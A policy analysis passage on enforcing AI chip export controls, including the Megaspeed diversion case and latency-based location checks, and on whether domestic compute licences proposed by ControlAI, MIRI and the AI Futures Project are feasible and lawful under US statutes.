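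Bloomberg reported in late November that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Chinese loan documents also list Blackwell equipment at a Shanghai facility, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, says it shipped racks to Malaysia under an export licence. If those racks ended up in Shanghai, the licence did not keep them in the approved country. But the data centre's link to Huang would not prove that Megaspeed supplied its chips.

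There is good evidence that some chips were unaccounted for in late 2025, but only weak evidence of where they went. They could have been in China, in storage or in a data centre that the auditors did not visit.

### Jensen Huang's testimony

Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, and he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Nvidia had previously said it had no evidence of diversion, but Huang told senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a supply chain in which the smuggler might be a "customers' customers' customer", and said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips or broken export law.

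On Megaspeed, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling but was still investigating. He said that servers often sit in boxes for weeks or months before a data centre installs them, and that during inspections Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put the company on the no-sale list, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

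This account is hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Two days before the hearing, House committees had questioned Huang for 11 hours. According to the Republican majority's summary, he could not recall or did not know why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, or how many chips it had sold. In November 2025 Nvidia had told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be, and that US officials had told it there was no need to cut Megaspeed off. Teter told a White House official in mid-2026 that Nvidia had ended the relationship because of bad publicity about Alice Huang, according to a person familiar with the call.

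These statements do not show that Huang lied. A chief executive may not know the details of one account, and a company can have several reasons for dropping a customer. But if Nvidia's inspectors were kept from some boxes in June 2025, the company should have been less confident in the assurance it gave that November. The case also shows why relying on sellers to police buyers is a weak safeguard. Nvidia could not make Megaspeed open a box, and it stood to lose billions of dollars in sales by accusing its customer.

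### BIS's inspectors, budget and backlog

BIS has recently completed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year, which are visits to buyers after delivery. These checks cover everything it controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts. The agency relies partly on export control officers stationed abroad. In 2025 it had about a dozen worldwide, and only one covered South-East Asia and Australia, the region where Megaspeed and most other suspected chip routes were.

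Congress gave BIS $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and $235 million for 2026. Megaspeed reportedly bought Nvidia hardware worth about 20 times the 2026 amount.

BIS also has to process licence applications. It handled about 38,000 in fiscal year 2023, taking 38 days on average. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck, and quoted an official who called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. The November 2026 rule will add applications for South-East Asia and Brazil.

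More staff would help with some of the work, such as checking serial numbers. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would fill 17,000 eight-chip servers. An inspector who read one serial number a minute for eight hours a day would need about 35 working days to check them all. A small team could do it in two weeks if every server were accessible and BIS had a reliable list to check against. But Megaspeed's servers were spread over several countries, some were in boxes, and the sales records were disputed.

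BIS inspectors also need the host government's permission. Singapore took part in the June 2025 visit, and Indonesian police carried out their own search on the FBI's behalf. Even with that cooperation, a count of servers is only accurate on the day inspectors make it, because the owner can move them afterwards.

### How a reply time limits a chip's distance

Location verification would let officials check on chips between visits. One method, suggested in the AI Diffusion Rule, is to time a chip's reply to a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. The signature shows which chip answered, and nobody can prepare the answer in advance because the number is new each time.

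Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so:

**Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Suppose a server in Singapore contacts a chip that its owner says is in Johor, just across the Malaysian border, and receives the signed reply 3 milliseconds later. At 200 kilometres per millisecond, the signal can have travelled no more than 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not there.

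Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 kilometres a second, so a cautious inspector would use that speed instead.

| Round-trip time from Singapore | Maximum distance through fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 milliseconds | 300 km | 450 km | The chip is not in mainland China |
| 12 milliseconds | 1,200 km | 1,800 km | The chip is not in mainland China |
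| 40 milliseconds | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | The chip could be in Johor or Shanghai |

The method's main limitation, shown in the last row, is that a slow reply does not prove that a chip is far away. Network congestion, an indirect cable route or the chip's own processing can also cause delay. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result. If several servers in different places run the test, each reply puts the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

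### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025 Nvidia described software that data-centre operators could install to monitor their chips' temperature, power use, errors and inventory. Reuters reported that the software could also estimate a chip's location from the time it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers, and that it would work first on Blackwell chips. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed this technology, called Fleet Intelligence, to help detect and prevent smuggling. Because installation is optional, the software mainly helps honest operators prove that their chips are where they should be.

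The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced AI chips have a location-verification mechanism before export. Exporters with a licence would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved to an unauthorised place or tampered with.

Under the version before Congress in November 2026, the mechanism could be facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Company statements would add little, given that prosecutors in other cases allege lies to sellers. A signed and timed reply from a chip would give BIS evidence that does not depend on the owner's word.

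The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, co-sponsors the bill. He says that when he raised the technical measures with Nvidia in private, its representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Still, it is difficult to call location checks infeasible when Nvidia's chief executive presents Fleet Intelligence as a tool for finding chips. "Untested" is a fairer criticism, because nobody has publicly shown that such a system works at scale with uncooperative owners.

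In November the bill was one of three chip-security measures that senators were considering for the annual defence bill. It is probably among the three that Senator Scott cleared for the final package, according to Faisal, but it was not yet law on 4 December.

### Accuracy, privacy, security and remote shutdown

How accurate a location check needs to be depends on where the chip is supposed to be. A reply within a few milliseconds is enough to distinguish Johor from mainland China. But Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a local server in less than a millisecond to rule out China. Supporters can argue that the check does not need to settle every case, because BIS could treat a slow or missing reply as a reason to ask questions or send an inspector, and penalise the owner only if the chip was not there. BIS would need to keep false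 alarms rare, or they would overwhelm the same small group of officers.

Customers may also worry about what the checks reveal. A timed reply need not include anything about the model a chip is running or the data it is processing. But regular replies from every chip would show how large each data centre is and when it expands, which competitors and foreign governments would like to know. Designers could limit this by having an independent operator run the servers and report only chips that fail the check. BIS already learns the location and quantity of chips from licence applications, so the loss of privacy would be greatest for buyers who currently need no licence. Optional monitoring software such as Nvidia's collects more than a location check requires, including how heavily the chips are used.

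The security objection is that any added software gives hackers another target, and one flaw could affect many chips. Nvidia has said that its program can only read information from the chips, not control them, and that it would publish the code that customers install so they can inspect it. A compulsory system could follow the same design. That would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the checks would still depend on the keys inside the chips staying secret.

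Foreign buyers' greatest fear is that the US government could switch off their chips. China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about this in July 2025, after American politicians called for tracking features. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote the following month that its chips do not have "kill switches" and should not, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. Supporters of location checks answer that replying to a message and obeying a shutdown command are separate functions, and that the bill does not require chips to have a shutdown function.

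That answer is correct about the mechanism, but buyers have some reason to worry about what might follow. The bill as introduced also directed officials to study further measures, including ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. A buyer in Riyadh or Jakarta could reasonably expect a later Congress to go further. Congress could reassure buyers by forbidding remote shutdown in the same law, but it would give up a tool that might be useful against smugglers.

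### Location checks in a case like Megaspeed

A chip in a crate has no power, so location checks would not have found the servers in Megaspeed's warehouses directly. But if every chip had to report its location within, say, 90 days of delivery, 50,000 missing reports would have stood out long before Nvidia's audit in late 2025. BIS could then have asked Megaspeed where the chips were and sent its one regional officer to the warehouses the company named. Location checks would be most useful for helping a small agency decide where to inspect.

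Chips that report their location would not have stopped Megaspeed's rental business. A server in Malaysia that Alibaba uses over the internet is where its owner says it is, so it would pass every location test. Finding out who uses it requires customer records, which the November 2026 rule makes data-centre operators check. The Chip Security Act would apply only to chips exported after its requirements took effect, so most chips already abroad would stay outside the system unless manufacturers could add the function through a software update.

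Enforcing a compute licence would require much of the same information as enforcing an export licence. An authority that knew the identity and approximate location of every advanced chip could compare the chips in a building with the number its owner was licensed to hold. It would still need to know who owned the chips, how they were connected and what they were training.

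## What halt plans ask for: licences for computing power at home

Some plans to halt or slow AI development would make American companies give the government this kind of information about their own chips. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes domestic licences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, has drafted a treaty. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would limit what American AI companies do with the chips they have.

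### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In that time, governments would build international institutions to oversee AI, and scientists would work out how to keep advanced AI under human control. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for American legislators, turns part of the plan into three licences.

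| Licence | Who needs it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | A plan for managing risks, including how to shut the model down |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres operating above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Hardware tracking and checks on customers |
| Application | Developers building products on a licensed model | A declaration of the product's purpose and sector |

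The application licence is lighter than the other two, with automatic approval for products that closely resemble ones already licensed.

The brief proposes that Congress turn the US AI Safety Institute, set up in 2023, into an independent agency outside the Commerce Department. The President would nominate its commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. An expert board would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a dangerous model.

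Some bans would apply below the thresholds too, including one on using AI systems to improve other AI systems. When ControlAI announced *A Narrow Path* on the forum LessWrong, a reader called this ban too unpopular to implement. ControlAI replied that the ban covered only systems "found" through mathematical optimisation, but a commenter pointed out that this describes nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT.

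According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight plans for international agreements, the full plan would also ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and clusters above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The American brief leaves out both limits.

### MIRI's inspected clusters

MIRI's stricter draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), describes a treaty led by the United States and China under which every member would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about three times that much.

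A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would have to show officials all its code and data, and could use only techniques on an approved list. (According to a note in the draft, such runs need only be reported, but the article itself requires approval.) Smaller runs would be free of controls. People could keep using existing models and train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP.

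A cluster outside a declared facility could have at most 16 H100-equivalents. Members would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and move it to a declared facility open to inspection. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work together. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers would therefore be within the limit, but adding a third in the same building would exceed it.

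Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely. Any transfer of AI chips, even within one country, would require 14 days' notice to the treaty's technical body and that body's approval. Broken chips would count as working chips until officials certified that they had been destroyed.

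Inspectors would continuously check what the chips were doing. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether it gave the same result. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

The draft keeps export licensing for countries outside the treaty, using terms from BIS's rules. Sales of AI chips to members would have a presumption of approval, and sales to non-members a presumption of denial.

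### The AI Futures Project's limits on use

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for slowing American companies. The group had spent less than a week on them and called them tentative.

The plan would start with a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models. The government could, for example, require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training. Later it could allow some development under one of two rules. The first would reserve at least 70 per cent of a company's computing power for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. The company would have to publish the results of the safety research and most of the code, so if it secretly used the safety share to improve its models, it would pay the whole cost but share the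 benefit with its competitors.

The alternative rule would allow companies to use an AI model in AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. In the long term, the group would prefer to limit risk itself, with outside assessors estimating how likely each company is to cause a catastrophe. The group gives an example limit of 1 per cent existential risk per month, which it admits is enormously high. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

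In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) developed the idea of limiting use for the same group in November. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In one example, a company cuts the share it uses to make models more capable from 64 to 19 per cent. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI rapidly improves itself. They do not expect this to be enough on its own, and would use the year to set up a more durable system, such as MIRI's.

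### The thresholds in H100-equivalents

ControlAI, MIRI and BIS measure clusters in different units. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so about 101 H100s provide 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 would take about 80 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing 80 years by the number of chips gives the times in the last column.

| Threshold | Original figure | H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP |
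|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI: cluster must be in an inspected facility | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 5 years |
| ControlAI: data centre needs a compute licence | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 101 | 9.5 months |
| US export law: supplier needs a licence to serve Chinese companies from abroad | 12,000,000 TPP | 758 | 39 days |
| *A Narrow Path*: cluster banned | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,100 | 3 days |

The American export threshold is 47 times the one MIRI proposes and more than seven times ControlAI's. Under the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company can rent 700 H100s in Osaka without anyone needing a licence, while MIRI's plan would send inspectors to an American university that owned 17.

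Scher and colleagues give two years instead of five for 16 H100s because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit. ControlAI's brief does not specify which kind of arithmetic its limit refers to. If it means 8-bit operations, a data centre would need a licence at about 51 H100s instead of 101. BIS avoided this ambiguity by multiplying speed by bit length.

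A data centre at ControlAI's compute threshold would need almost eight years to reach the same brief's training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the compute licence covers many sites that could not train such a model alone in any practical time. Setting the threshold this low makes it harder to split a large run among unlicensed sites, since a developer would need ten sites just below the limit to finish in about nine and a half months. President Biden's 2023 order, by contrast, required reports only on clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, a thousand times ControlAI's limit.

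### What the plans add to export licensing

| Addition | US export rules in December 2026 | The plans |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic owners | An American company needs no licence to buy and run chips at home | ControlAI would license American data centres, and MIRI would have them inspected |
| Chips already installed | A lawful owner can usually keep and use them without renewing anything | MIRI would register existing clusters, and ControlAI would license their operation |
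| Control by use as well as by customer | Licences depend mainly on the destination and the customer, with a few forbidden uses | Limits depend on the size of a training run, or on the share of computing power spent on improving models |
| Continuous inspection | Officials make occasional visits | MIRI would have permanent checks on site, and the AI Futures Project would place auditors inside companies |
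| Governments bound too | The US government may build any cluster it likes | MIRI's treaty would limit its members' own projects |

Finding existing chips would be a large task. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues argue that a system covering only new chips would not be enough, because developers could still use today's chips to train dangerous AI, even if those chips became a small share of the world's total.

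Controlling computing power by its use requires a definition of restricted work that companies cannot evade by relabelling what they do. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does. They propose a narrower one that still lets companies do safety research and serve customers, but they would rather restrict some harmless work than allow harmful work. Export officers rarely have to make this kind of judgement, because a customer's address and ownership are easier to establish than the purpose of an experiment.

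Inspection would also change how regulators learn the size of a training run. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments that have set compute thresholds have so far relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

ControlAI's brief does not mention government data centres. The armed forces or an intelligence agency could continue work that the licences had stopped elsewhere if the licences applied only to companies. MIRI's draft bans member governments from carrying out prohibited training runs themselves, and gives the United States and China the right to check on each other.

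### Better algorithms and a shrinking threshold

A limit on FLOP restricts how much arithmetic a developer can do, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less arithmetic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many AI tests on a single scale to compare models from different years, then separates the effect of more computing power from that of better software. According to Epoch AI's summary, the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. An earlier paper by Ho, which MIRI used for its draft, found a threefold annual fall.

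MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher range, 16× to 60× per year. A reply to the post objected that a few models, including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, produced most of the effect. Their developers had used a lot of computing power to make up for inefficient algorithms, which made later models look unusually efficient by comparison.

The next table shows how long the compute requirement would take to fall a hundredfold at each rate. A hundredfold is the gap between MIRI's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP and the 10²² FLOP threshold below which no approval is needed.

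| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years |

The objection grew stronger in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes later training as well as the first stage, and warned that small unmonitored clusters may soon be dangerous. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models might still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Even so, a threshold at that level would have missed most of the 2026 Claude models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA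 for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) had described it as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled model weights from the same level.

One reply is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends treating a threshold as a first filter, with a procedure for updating it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes using tests of AI capabilities to set the threshold. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

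Lower thresholds, however, cover smaller clusters, which are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably identify data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, because of their large cooling equipment. They rely largely on one study, whose software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s is about 600 times smaller than a cluster of 10,000, and its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Inspectors would have to rely on sales records and informants to find clusters that small.

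MIRI's main answer is to slow progress in algorithms. Its treaty would restrict research that makes AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues believe this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They acknowledge that the idea is controversial. MIRI adds that the restrictions would become harder to enforce if AI systems that can do this research became widespread.

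Small clusters may also benefit less from new algorithms than the average rates suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an invented example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient.

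A regulator could also regulate any developer that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests. Because this trigger does not depend on any single training run, it would keep the leading companies under supervision even as their models became cheaper to train. However, it would not catch a small developer using efficient methods.

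The objection is decisive against a fixed threshold. A compute licence with adjustable limits would work for longer, but with a sixfold improvement each year, probably for only a few years unless governments also slowed research.

### Gains from later training and from running models

Developers also improve a model after its first stage of training by using reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives a reward for success, and by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Models that reason this way first appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI reports that their top score on its capability index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

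MIRI's draft covers part of this problem by counting reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as training. It does not count better prompting, which leaves the model unchanged, and it allows owners to run existing models in inspected facilities. Scher and colleagues reply that they want to stop development before anyone builds a model that is dangerous to run. If such a model already existed, governments would have to control its use as well, which would require more intrusive checks.

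A limit in FLOP/s handles this better because it applies to a cluster whatever its chips are doing. *Keep the Future Human*, a plan by Anthony Aguirre, combines a cap on training with a ceiling of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 101,000 H100s, on any cluster.

The pause proposed by the AI Futures Project has a related weakness, since a company could use the permitted work to prepare for later training. An outside firm might pay to run the company's model, collect its best answers and sell them back to the company as training data. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

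OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree on limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought this much better than using compute alone, because loss reflects improvements in efficiency. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. It would also be of little use for a compute licence, since an inspector cannot work out a model's loss by counting chips.

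### Capture of the regulator

ControlAI proposes funding the regulator through fees from the companies it licenses, as the United States does with its drug regulator. This would save public money, but the agency's income would depend on an industry it might have to shut down. Large AI companies could also press for expensive licence conditions that smaller competitors cannot afford.

Some supporters of regulation answer that it would affect few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* notes that only a handful can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. But a compute licence starting at about 101 H100s would cover many more owners than a training licence. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres large enough to power that many chips, although most contain ordinary servers.

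ControlAI's limit on each party's seats would make it harder for one administration to take over the agency, but it would do less about lobbying, because a company can lobby commissioners of both parties. A simple numerical rule offers more protection. The AI Futures Project argues that a limit on computing power applies equally to every company, so an official who took a bribe to ignore a breach would be easier to catch than an assessor who gave a biased estimate of risk. The group recognises that its own preferred option is weaker in this respect. The H20 and H200 sales support its argument, because officials with wide discretion over licences used that discretion to obtain a share of the revenue.

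MIRI's draft would make it harder for a company to capture its regulators, since a developer would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. But either government could abuse its veto by blocking a harmless project that would help the other.

### Surveillance of owners and customers

All three plans would give outsiders information that companies now keep private. ControlAI's plan would require licensees to identify their customers. Under MIRI's draft, foreign inspectors would work inside American data centres, and governments would interview researchers to check that they were not doing banned work.

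The chip rules would apply directly to few private individuals. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. For approved training runs, officials would examine data under supervision, and inspectors could not take storage devices away. Cloud providers already have records that show how much computing a customer uses and roughly what kind.

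Scher and colleagues hope that security features built into chips will eventually replace some inspectors, and expect reliable versions to take two to five years. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems as auditors, because a company could wipe the auditor's memory after each inspection.

These replies apply better to ordinary users than to AI researchers, since MIRI's restrictions on research would cover even people who owned no chips. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts some export controls and customer checks but argues that stricter controls carry greater risks of their own. Of the three plans, MIRI's is the most open to that criticism. Its supporters can reply that inspection lets the chips stay in use, and that the alternative would be to destroy them.

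### Losing the lead to a rival

A domestic licence would slow American developers while foreign ones continued. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but expects China to need about a year to close it. It argues that much of China's progress comes from training on the answers of American models and using American algorithms, so an American pause would slow China too. The group would also use the pause to improve security at American companies, because it thinks Chinese spies could otherwise steal their best models. If China came close to taking the lead, the United States could resume development.

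Both estimates imply that if only the United States halted, it could do so for about a year at most before losing its lead. Export licences would matter more during that year, because the number of advanced chips in China would affect how quickly Chinese developers caught up.

MIRI's solution is a halt that binds China too. Scher and colleagues expect that even a joint halt would last only a couple of years unless the US and China enforced it worldwide, since developers elsewhere would eventually catch up. They also concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to one. MIRI therefore proposes starting with smaller steps. One of the first is for each country to track its own AI chips. A domestic compute licence would provide the records needed for this, whether or not a treaty followed.

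A long halt would create a further danger if it ended suddenly. The AI Futures Project warns that unused computing power could build up during an agreement and allow very fast development once the agreement collapsed. MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. A country would also have to give 12 months' notice before leaving and use that time to help the other members ensure it could not build superintelligence afterwards. But a government leaving in order to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate.

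## Whether US law could support a domestic compute licence

No federal statute clearly lets the government make American companies get permission before they own or run AI chips. Congress could pass one, but a President who wanted to act sooner would have to rely on a law written for another purpose. In its August 2026 plan, the AI Futures Project wrote that the government "could already require US companies to pace frontier AI development today". A reader commented on the post that "there is no law that lets anyone do this". Whether existing law is enough depends on the Export Control Reform Act, the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

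### The Export Control Reform Act inside the United States

The Export Control Reform Act gives the President two main powers. One covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, but not sales between American companies. The other covers the activities of "United States persons, wherever located", so it applies within the United States, but only to activities related to particular weapons, such as missiles and biological weapons, or to a few other subjects, including foreign military, security and intelligence services.

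A "United States person" includes anyone in the country and any company organised under American law, even one with a Chinese parent. BIS could therefore require a data centre in Virginia to get a licence before training a model for a foreign intelligence service. The Act also covers activities that "may support" the design of biological weapons, and a government lawyer could argue that training a very capable model counts as such support. That argument is weak for a company training a general-purpose model, because it is not working on a weapon. Courts also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes in 2024.

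Congress could extend this power with a short amendment, as it did in 2022 when it added foreign security services to the list. If Congress added the training of AI models above a certain size, BIS could license that training anywhere in the country, using its existing staff and procedures. Owning idle chips would need no licence, because this power covers only activities.

The rules on foreigners inside the United States add little support for a domestic compute licence. The Act treats releasing technology to them as an export, but it defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use an item (U.S. Code). Without the current exemption for chips, a company might need a licence to show restricted designs to a Chinese engineer in Texas, but not to sell the engineer a finished chip there.

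The Act could, however, support a register of chips. It allows BIS to require Americans to provide any information it needs to carry out the export rules (U.S. Code). Prosecutors in Operation Gatekeeper allege that smugglers posed as domestic customers, so BIS could argue that it needs to know who buys chips in bulk in the United States. If a court agreed, sellers might have to report serial numbers and buyers' names. BIS could not use this power to refuse an ordinary domestic sale.

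### The Defense Production Act and the 2023 reporting duty

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the government direct industry towards military needs. President Biden used it in October 2023 to require companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that developers had to describe their plans for reducing risks and share the results of safety tests, but did not have to run any particular test.

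The order also required anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second to report its location and total computing power. This requirement covered American owners and chips they already had, but it gave the government no power to refuse permission.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation that would have turned these duties into quarterly reports. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. It had not finalized the regulation when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

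A licence would need a different part of the Act, which lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that, read literally, this part might let the government take so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could carry out the largest training runs. The AI Futures Project's reader objects that Congress meant the power to increase factory production, so using it to limit what data centres do would reverse its purpose.

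There is a partial answer to this objection, because officials used the Act during the Korean War to restrict civilian use of metals such as copper and aluminium. But they did so to save the metal for weapons, whereas a halt would leave chips idle or limit what their owners did with them. Before controlling the general distribution of a material, the President must also find that it is scarce, that it is essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. The government could use this power to get chips before other buyers, but it is a poor basis for licensing everyone else. The maximum penalty for wilfully breaching an allocation order, a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, is also small for a large company.

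### Emergency powers after the tariff case

The wording of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) comes closest to describing a compute licence. In a national emergency, the President may use "instructions, licenses, or otherwise" to regulate or prohibit the "holding" or "use" of property. But a foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in that property, and the threat must come mainly from outside the United States.

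Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs on nearly all imports. On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The six justices in the majority agreed that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. They disagreed about the major questions doctrine, under which courts read a statute as granting a power of great economic and political importance only if Congress has said so clearly.

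| Justices | Does IEEPA authorise tariffs? | Major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Applies, even though IEEPA is an emergency law and tariffs affect foreign affairs |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Unnecessary, because ordinary interpretation gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | Should not prevent the President from using IEEPA in this way |

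The AI Futures Project's reader takes the tariff case to mean that the Court refused to exempt foreign affairs from the major questions doctrine. But only three justices joined that part of the opinion, and they limited their reasoning to tariffs. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous".

The ruling leaves more room for a licence than for a tariff. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that tariffs differ "in kind, not degree" from the powers IEEPA lists, such as blocking and prohibiting transactions. A licence to hold property is much closer to those powers. But Roberts also counted it against the tariffs that no President had used the Act to impose them in half a century, and the same would be true of a licence for American data centres.

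IEEPA's requirement that a foreigner have an interest in the property is a bigger obstacle. Once an American company has bought a Taiwanese-made chip outright, usually no foreigner has an interest in it. A court could reject a general domestic licence on this ground alone, without considering the major questions doctrine. IEEPA might still support licences for Chinese-owned data centres in the United States, or for Chinese customers renting chips there, which BIS's November 2026 rule does not cover.

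### Identity checks for cloud customers

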